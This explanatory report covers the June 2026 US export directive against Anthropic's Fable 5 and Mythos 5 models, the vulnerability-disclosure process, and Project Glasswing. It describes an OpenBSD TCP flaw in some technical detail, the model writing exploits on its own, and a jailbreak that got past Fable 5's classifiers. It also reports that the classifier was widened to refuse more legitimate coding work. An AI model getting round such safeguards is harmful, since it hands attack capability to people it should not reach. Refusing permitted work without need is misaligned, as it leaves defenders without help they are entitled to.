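# Export restrictions on foreign access to frontier AI models and their effect on international cyber defence

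## Models that find software flaws, and how flaws are reported across borders

On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. The order, here called the June directive, in effect barred every foreign national from using them. The department withdrew it on 30 June. The directive was an export control, a rule that makes it illegal to transfer an item or technology to foreigners without a government licence. Governments have long applied such rules to weapons and machine tools. This one applied to a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models available at the time, which organisations in several countries were already using to find and repair flaws in their software.

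A hospital in Lyon and a bank in Ohio may run the same operating system, and the people who repair it may live in neither country. If only some countries have the best tool for finding flaws, it is unclear whether the others will still learn of its findings in time. To judge that, readers need to know how a flaw gets from its finder to a fix, and what AI models have added to that process.

### From flaw to fix

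A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or sequence of steps that uses it, and a patch is the change that removes the flaw. While no patch exists, security researchers call the flaw a zero-day, because the people responsible for the software have had zero days to fix it. Once a patch is released, the flaw is called an N-day, and it remains dangerous because many users install updates late or never.

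People who find software flaws can rarely fix them. In a commercial product, only the vendor (the company that sells it) can do so. In open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, a maintainer, often a volunteer, has to make the fix. The customary practice is coordinated disclosure, because publishing a flaw at once would reveal it to attackers and staying silent would leave it in place for someone else to find. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor or maintainer, both sides keep it from the public for an agreed period (the disclosure embargo), and the details are published after a patch or when the period ends.

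Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives maintainers 90 days for reports they receive in 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, the target drops to 30 days for the most serious flaws, 45 for the rest, and seven for any that attackers are already using. Under the new rules, Anthropic also aims to take a finding to an outside coordinator if the maintainer does not respond within 15 days. This coordinator can be a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which handles flaws and attacks for a country. It warns the operators of power grids and hospitals, and it can pass reports between a finder and a vendor who have no other way to contact each other.

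Many flaws also get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that people in different countries can be sure they mean the same flaw. CVE-2026-4747, for example, is a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that let an attacker run code on a remote machine without logging in. Anthropic (2026) lists it on its disclosure dashboard.

A flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system, went through most of these steps in early 2026. OpenBSD runs on many firewalls and routers and has a reputation for security. Its developers work in several countries under a project leader in Canada. Claude Mythos Preview, the first of the models at issue here, found the flaw. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account, describes it in full.

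The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for TCP, the protocol computers use to confirm which data have arrived. Since 1998 OpenBSD has supported selective acknowledgement, which lets a receiver that is missing bytes 11 to 14 of a stream confirm 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, so that the sender resends only the gap. The sender keeps a list of these gaps. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the sender deletes the gaps it fills and adds any new gap further on to the end of the list. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. It also mishandled the case where a single acknowledgement led it to delete the only gap on the list and add a new one. The code tried to attach the new gap to an entry that no longer existed, and the machine crashed.

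The range has to start at or before the existing gap and also after everything acknowledged so far, which is possible only because of how OpenBSD compared byte numbers. TCP numbers its bytes with 32-bit integers that wrap round to zero, and OpenBSD treated *a* as coming before *b* if *a* − *b*, read as a signed 32-bit integer, was negative. That works only while the two lie within 2^31 of each other. Suppose the gap begins at *h*, the highest acknowledged byte is *h* + *k*, with *k* small, and an attacker sends a range that starts at *s* = *h* + 2^31. Then *s* − *h* is 2^31, which a signed 32-bit integer stores as −2^31, so *s* seems to come before the gap. And (*h* + *k*) − *s* is *k* − 2^31, which is also negative, so *s* also seems to come after the highest acknowledged byte. Both conditions then hold and the machine crashes, so anyone who could reach an OpenBSD machine over TCP could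 crash it repeatedly.

OpenBSD (2026) made a very small code change on 19 March so that the code ignores a range with an implausible start and never appends to an empty list. A day later the developer bluhm (2026), in *OpenBSD Errata*, announced patches for versions 7.7 and 7.8. The formal notice is dated 25 March, and Anthropic published the details thirteen days later, on 7 April. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, points out that anyone who used the standard update tool was protected before the headlines appeared, and thinks the flaw was probably never exploited in practice. OpenBSD filed the patch as a "reliability fix", and the notice has no CVE number, whereas several security fixes on the same list do. Someone who tracks flaws only by CVE number could easily have missed it.

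An American company's model found this flaw, a project with a leader in Canada fixed it, and users everywhere could install the patch on the same day. Neither the project nor the users needed the model to do this.

A published patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. When Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a CVE number and the identifier of the public code change, it wrote working exploits without human help. Each exploit had previously taken a skilled researcher days or weeks. Users in any country now have less time to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

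### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The company says that it did not train the model specifically to break software and that the skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's launch statement, reported thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

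Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a demonstration if it found something. To spread the search, the researchers first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then assigned separate copies to separate files, starting with the most likely. A final copy checked whether each report was real and important. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. The run that found the crash cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

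Earlier models could already find flaws, but Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, a further barrier that a real attacker would have to get past. On a collection of open-source programs, Opus 4.6 achieved a single crash at the third of five severity levels, while Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

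In April, most of these claims were hard for outsiders to check. More than 99 per cent of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later which reports it had already written. Hired experts reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases, and the company extrapolated from this sample to thousands of flaws. The three new flaws that the technical post describes at most length are also less alarming than the headline claims. The one in OpenBSD caused a crash. Carlini and colleagues thought the second, in the video library FFmpeg, would be hard to exploit, and Mythos Preview failed to build a working exploit for the third.

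The FreeBSD flaw is better evidence. The model, on its own, wrote an exploit for it that gave someone without a password full control of a server, and the flaw is now in the public record. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), adds evidence from outside the company that the model is a step up over earlier ones.

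In the system card, the safety document published alongside the model, Anthropic attributes its decision to withhold the model to this "large increase in capabilities". Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) add in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's skill at exploits was one of the main reasons. They were more worried by its ability to join several flaws into a complete attack than by its ability to find the flaws.

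The argument for a restricted release is that it gives the most important defenders a head start. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but they think attackers might gain more in the short run if companies release such models carelessly. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until it breaks. People also feared fuzzers when they were new, and they are now a standard tool of defence. Anthropic did not expect the head start to last. In June it predicted that many other AI companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months.

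### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the head start Project Glasswing. It gave Mythos Preview to organisations of its own choosing, for defensive work on their own systems and on open-source code. Eleven outside partners stood in the announcement: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic did not name them. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic loosened in May, as Tech Brew reported. (The programme has since changed shape. On 6 October 2026 Anthropic said that its members would move into one tier of a wider verification scheme for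 security professionals.)

Nearly all the organisations known to be in the first group were American. The heads of Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs confirmed that their banks had the model, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA on 20 April, and unnamed sources said Bank of America and Citigroup had it too. Senior banking and regulatory sources in Europe knew of no European financial institution with access. Christian Sewing, the head of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access, but he thought it right to limit it for now.

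Public agencies in Europe were in a similar position. Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos in April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. Britain was the exception, since UK AISI had already tested the model.

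Reports of flaws in shared software reach maintainers anywhere through coordinated disclosure, but access to Mythos still mattered for private code. Anthropic's disclosure rules cover open-source code, and closed code only where the company has permission to search it. Outsiders cannot search a payment system that a bank wrote for itself without the bank's permission, so a bank without Mythos had to examine its system with weaker tools. Carlini and colleagues advised everyone outside the programme to start with models already on sale, which they thought would find many hundreds of flaws for a typical company or project that had never used them to look. Mythos Preview would find more flaws, and more serious ones.

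Anthropic wanted to give more organisations access to its Mythos model that spring, and the White House objected. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 29 April. The plan would have added about 70 companies to the existing 50 or so, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, for the total of 120 given in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Everything known about the objection comes from unnamed sources. An administration official confirmed it to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*). The Journal's sources said officials doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more users without slowing down the government's own work with the model. The National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage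 and defends government networks, was one of the model's government users.

The other reported ground was the risk of misuse, which, like the first, had nothing to do with users' nationality. The risk was already real. On the day of the April announcement, a small group in a private online forum got into Mythos without permission, according to Bloomberg, which relied on one source and on documents it had seen.

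An Anthropic spokesperson said in a statement to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was in "collaborative conversations with the government on bringing additional parties in". On 18 May the Financial Times, in an article that The Irish Times carried, reported that Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute the model more widely. The article gave no source for this. If the report is right, an informal request was enough to stop the membership from growing for some weeks.

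In the meantime, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the G20 countries, on weaknesses that the model had found in the financial system's defences. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, had requested the briefing, according to two unnamed people. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank demanded access to the model itself, The Next Web reported. In May, Anthropic's rival OpenAI offered the European Commission its own new model, according to IAPP.

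### The June expansion and the offer to ENISA

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project, roughly twice the number that the White House had opposed in April. Anthropic said only that the expansion followed "several weeks of close collaboration" with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model. Many ran or supplied power, water, healthcare and communications systems, which the first group had hardly covered. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

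Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200. Anthropic declined to name the additions. The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea and credited the list to an Anthropic blog post, but the company's announcement names no countries. A one-line summary in Latent Space's *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* (2026) mentions NATO, Samsung, SK and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), citing unnamed sources. Anthropic confirmed that the programme had become international, but the evidence for which foreign organisations were in it on 11 June is mostly hearsay.

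The offer to ENISA is better documented. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported it on 1 June, citing unnamed people. A Commission spokesman then confirmed it to the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Newswav. *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* (Dubois and Murgia, 2026) quotes an ENISA spokesperson as saying, "It's been offered but the conditions are still being agreed." Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source close to the talks as saying that the EU first had to set up a framework for secure access on its own side. ENISA therefore had no working access when the June directive came. It began testing about three months after the offer, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

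### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the members of Project Glasswing, who could switch to it from Mythos Preview at less than half the price. Anthropic estimated that Mythos 5 was about as strong as Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model in what Anthropic's system card calls "two configurations", which differ in what stands between the model and the user.

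Fable 5 has a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that watch for requests in risky areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous requests. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions set off a classifier, and admitted that some of those would be harmless. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity classifiers lifted. Anthropic calls Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview "Mythos-class" models.

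Fable 5 thus had the skills of Mythos 5, but its classifiers kept the public from using them. A jailbreak could defeat these safeguards by phrasing or arranging requests so that the classifiers fail to catch them. Anthropic had paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, which would work on any request. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced none, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first look. The company wrote that it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks altogether. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale.

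## The ban of 12 June 2026 and its withdrawal

Fable 5 went on sale on Tuesday 9 June, and by Friday night nobody could use it. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection (Axios, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a call that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. Bessent was leading the administration's response to Mythos, largely because officials feared what attackers with such a model could do to the financial system. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the June directive to this call. It is the fullest account of the week and draws on interviews with more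 than half a dozen people on different sides of the dispute, though most of them are unnamed.

On Friday morning Bessent spoke with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and others. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), published by Politico, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with about half a dozen officials, who wanted him to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. He told them that the bypass was narrow and the safeguards were sound. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time.

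### The letter of 12 June

The government did not publish the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes, but there is little doubt about its contents. Bloomberg saw a copy and quoted the central passage in a report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A US official also confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

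Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license", a permit that officials grant case by case, before it exported, re-exported or transferred the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". He expressly included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to release the models to a German engineer in Seattle as well as to one in Munich. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date for the requirement. He cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence purposes, but he did not explain why he was applying them to these two models.

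Lutnick's order did not forbid Americans to use either model, but Anthropic switched off both for everyone by about 10 p.m. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, including foreign nationals. Mythos 5 went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted, but American banks and software companies employ foreign nationals. If one of them had opened Mythos 5 the next morning, Anthropic would have made an unlicensed export. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

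Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, wrote that the company "chose" to remove the models from the market completely. This is true in the narrow sense that Anthropic could in principle have kept Mythos 5 running for any organisation able to guarantee that only Americans used it. But few organisations could have given that guarantee on a Friday evening, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if a guarantee proved wrong. The shutdown also gave officials what they had asked Amodei for that afternoon.

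### Who lost access and who kept it

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that night, described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The model had been on sale for only three days, so this presumably means everyone who could have used the model rather than those who had. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the MP Al Carns as saying that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using it.

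American members of Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5, as did foreign members. South Korean government agencies and companies had only just joined the project, according to *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Park, 2026).

Anthropic's other models remained available. The company wrote that the order would leave "all other Anthropic models" unaffected, and that wording would include Mythos Preview, although the company did not name it. Glasswing members who had not yet switched to Mythos 5 would then have kept a tool nearly as strong. Foreign members could be less sure of this, because Lutnick had written of "the Mythos or Fable models", and a cautious lawyer could read that phrase as covering the Preview.

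Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies' cyber capabilities as "stunted by the loss" but gives no example. A foreign bank that still had Mythos Preview lost fairly little in June, but one that had joined on 2 June and was waiting for its first login may have lost all its access.

### What Amazon found

Both sides accept that the Amazon report preceded the order. Anthropic confirmed on 30 June that the order followed the government's discovery of the report, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on technology, had written on 13 June that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had come forward with a jailbreak. Almost no one else in the administration gave a named account, but Sacks did not witness the events he described. His post, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*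 (2026) reproduces in part, begins by saying that he had talked to people inside and outside government and was setting out "what I believe to be true".

Accounts differ on how the report reached the White House. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the bypass on a call about something else, and that officials referred him to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback on the model. Axios's sources said that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share the report, and that at least five other companies called them that evening and the next morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks, which fits Politico's version best but does not confirm it.

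The bypass was a way of wording requests so that Fable 5 pointed out software flaws its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic called the flaws minor, relatively simple and already known, and wrote that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. A company source later told Reuters, in a report carried by TechCentral, that the flaws already had patches.

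Anthropic spent the next two weeks checking its claim and published the results on 30 June. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model the company tried could also produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing specific to Mythos.

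Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests without the report. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a firm that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, did read it. Anthropic had sent it to her for comment before anyone expected an export control, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have seen it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she judged that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive help and that nothing in the report should have set off an export control. She is a strong source on what the report contained, but she received it from one party to the dispute and has long opposed export controls that restrict security work.

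The only sign of a contrary technical judgement comes from an unnamed White House official, who told Cai and Haslett that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Nobody has published the agency's conclusions, so it is impossible to tell whether its experts thought the output itself was dangerous or merely confirmed that the safeguards had failed.

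The two sides were arguing about different things. Anthropic focused on the model's output, arguing that an attacker gains nothing by getting code from Fable 5 if a small, older model can write the same code. Sacks focused on the safeguards, because only they separated a public product from the full skills of Mythos, and he found it hard to see how a flaw in them could not be serious. An administration official made a related point to Axios, saying that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level.

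The official's argument would be conclusive if Amazon's technique could give access to the skills that only Mythos has, such as combining several flaws into a complete attack. Anthropic and Moussouris found no sign of this in the report. Officials may have feared that one way around the safeguard meant there were others, which is reasonable when a safeguard is only days old. But they did not make that argument in public, and it would apply to every model with safeguards.

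### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Sacks wrote that the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that "Dario refused", and that the government then issued the order "reluctantly". An official also told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get a pause (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*). A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said none of this would have happened had Anthropic moved to fix the problem or pause access.

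People on Anthropic's side give a different account but do not really contradict the central charge. They say the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. Amodei argued that the threat was a misunderstanding and withdrew the models only when the letter compelled him to.

The demand came at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic until 2:30 to comply. The letter arrived almost three hours after that deadline. The ultimatum was sudden, but in practice the argument lasted all afternoon, so the timing does little to support either side. Officials complained that Amodei was hard to reach because he was at a wellness retreat. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "absolutely false", and a person close to the company said he was on the phone within 75 minutes of the first request.

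Anthropic knew roughly what the government was worried about, which also weakens its complaint that it got no details. Amazon had promptly told the company about the bypass, according to Herrera and Nolan, and by Friday night Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. But when it published its statement, it still had only "verbal evidence" and no written account of why the government considered the matter serious.

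On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about the ban. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what would have to happen for the department to lift the requirement, and requested answers by 26 June.

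### The reports about China

On 13 June, Albergotti gave a separate explanation in Semafor, reporting that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. He cited one unnamed person and did not know which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House had found out. If the suspicion was right, the risks included distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its talks with the company about the jailbreak and the export controls.

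The story changed in later coverage. Nolan's summary in Fortune said the Chinese-linked group had used the same jailbreak that Amazon had discovered, which would have connected the two explanations. Albergotti's article, at least as it stood on the evening of 13 June, made no such link. Two weeks later, Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) gave a much milder account of the original scoop, in which the American concern was that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The partner in question was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

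There is better evidence that the concern involved a customer rather than an intruder. The Washington Post, which Herrera and Nolan summarise, reported that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations it wanted to admit to Project Glasswing. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later told officials of some 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic confirmed to Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecoms company, and said Anthropic did so quickly.

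Wired identified the firm as SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. According to Tom's Hardware, Wired reported that officials did not threaten export controls when they asked for the company's removal. SK Telecom earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China.

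If the Post is right, the Korean case had already damaged officials' trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 existed as a product, and the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls. The Amazon report would then have prompted an order that part of the government already wanted. The Post relies on anonymous sources, and Gizmodo points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the newspaper. The account is convenient for Amazon because it traces the order to something other than a call by Amazon's chief executive. That is no reason to dismiss it, particularly as Anthropic's side has confirmed the part about the telecoms company.

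Many observers suspected that the order stemmed from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection. Dean Ball, who had worked briefly in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The evidence made public by the end of June does not settle the question. The bypass and Amodei's refusal to pull the model are well established. The only evidence for a China-linked intruder is one person's account, and Semafor's own later wording suggests that the intruder may never have existed.

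### Two weeks of talks

Officials disagreed on what would end the ban. Sacks wanted Anthropic to patch the jailbreak and called the problem easy to resolve. But on the first day an official had given Axios a condition that Anthropic could do nothing about: the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

Senior Anthropic technical staff reached Washington that weekend and met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts, officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can currently build. By Thursday Politico was reporting work on a deal to restore both models and include a joint method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is. Meanwhile, Amodei took his case to the G7 summit in France, and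 security experts signed an open letter to Lutnick.

Amodei then stepped back. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks said Amodei's hands-off role had reduced the friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

### The letter of 26 June

In his second letter, addressed to Brown, Lutnick cited "significant progress". He wrote that his department had weighed the models' "diversion risks" (the risk of them reaching people who should not have them) and had found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners". Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations listed in the letter's annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign employees.

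The clause about foreign employees meant that American companies on the list no longer had to separate their staff by nationality, the difficulty that had forced Anthropic to cut off American organisations two weeks earlier. An Indian engineer at a listed company in California could use Mythos 5 again, but an engineer at a bank in Mumbai still could not.

Semafor reported more than 100 approved organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies. Roughly 200 firms had access to Mythos at the start of the month, so the list left out a large part of the programme, including all of its foreign members. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and left the status of Fable 5 unchanged.

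On the same day, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI is not reported to have received an export order, but the effect on its foreign customers was similar for a time.

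### The letter of 30 June and what Anthropic agreed to

Four days later, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a third letter, which Reuters saw. In it he recorded three undertakings by Anthropic, which *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also lists. The company would look for security risks in the models and deal with them. It would work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models. It would also tell the government about any malicious activity.

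Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". This lets him act even if Anthropic does everything it promised. It also gives force to promises that are otherwise rather vague, since "protocols and standards" could mean almost anything. On 2 June Trump had signed an executive order that invites AI companies to show the government their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, but after 30 June Anthropic had much less freedom to decline, because it had promised to cooperate on models it had not yet built and the licence requirement could return if officials found its cooperation inadequate.

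Anthropic gave a longer version of its promises on the same day:

- Designated parts of the US government would get earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and Anthropic staff would work beside the government's testers.
- The company would quickly notify officials of serious jailbreaks and misuse, and would show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It would set up teams for joint research and supply computing power for it.
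- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also agreed to take part in a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the executive order had called for. The US government is the only government that receives information under these commitments, though Anthropic mentioned "effective global coordination" as a hope for later.

Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on Wednesday 1 July. Lutnick said in a public post that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*. A month earlier, the model had needed no approval.

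Access to Mythos 5 returned more slowly. The letter of 30 June removed the need for a licence to export it, but Anthropic wrote that day that it had restored the model to "a set of US organizations" and was still coordinating with the government on the other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. An update on 1 July announced that access to both models was restored, but did not list the members who had it. Although the export control had ended, access for a foreign hospital or power company in the programme still depended on an understanding between Anthropic and Washington. The company had also accepted such limits in the spring, when the White House objected to its expansion plan without using any legal power.

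### The new safeguard and its cost

Anthropic secured Fable 5's return partly by adding a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says that the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model might give information too limited to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, experts in Lutnick's own department thought well of the safeguards that he had judged inadequate on 12 June.

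The classifier wrongly blocks some ordinary programming work. Because no classifier can read a user's intentions, its designers have to decide how suspicious a request must look before they block it. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer dangerous ones, and calls these blocked but harmless requests a safety margin. It had made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had got requests within this margin past the classifier, but no dangerous ones. To block the technique, the company had to block more harmless requests, and it acknowledged that Fable 5 would now refuse legitimate coding and debugging work more often. It did not publish how much more often, or update the share of flagged sessions it had reported at launch.

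Moussouris had warned before the model returned that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and afterwards complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders and burn excess compute". A classifier cannot easily distinguish finding a flaw to fix it from finding one to attack, at least in the early steps.

Neither side discussed the fact that blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's own tests, could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. If those tests were sound, a person who tries Amazon's technique now may get much the same answer from this weaker model, provided that its own safeguards let the request through. The new classifier would then mainly protect the public against the possibility, which Amazon did not demonstrate, that the same wording might one day draw out skills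 that only a Mythos-class model has. That benefit might justify some false alarms, which affect programmers who use Fable 5 to repair their own code, but it is smaller than a figure of 99 per cent suggests.

Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, so that governments would have a better basis than alarm for judging them. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score close to zero on the first. It might score higher on the last two, since Anthropic had described the technique as simple. The draft has no rule for weighing a high score on one criterion against a low score on another,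 which is roughly the question Amodei and Bessent had spent the afternoon of 12 June arguing about.

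## How export law reaches a model used over the internet

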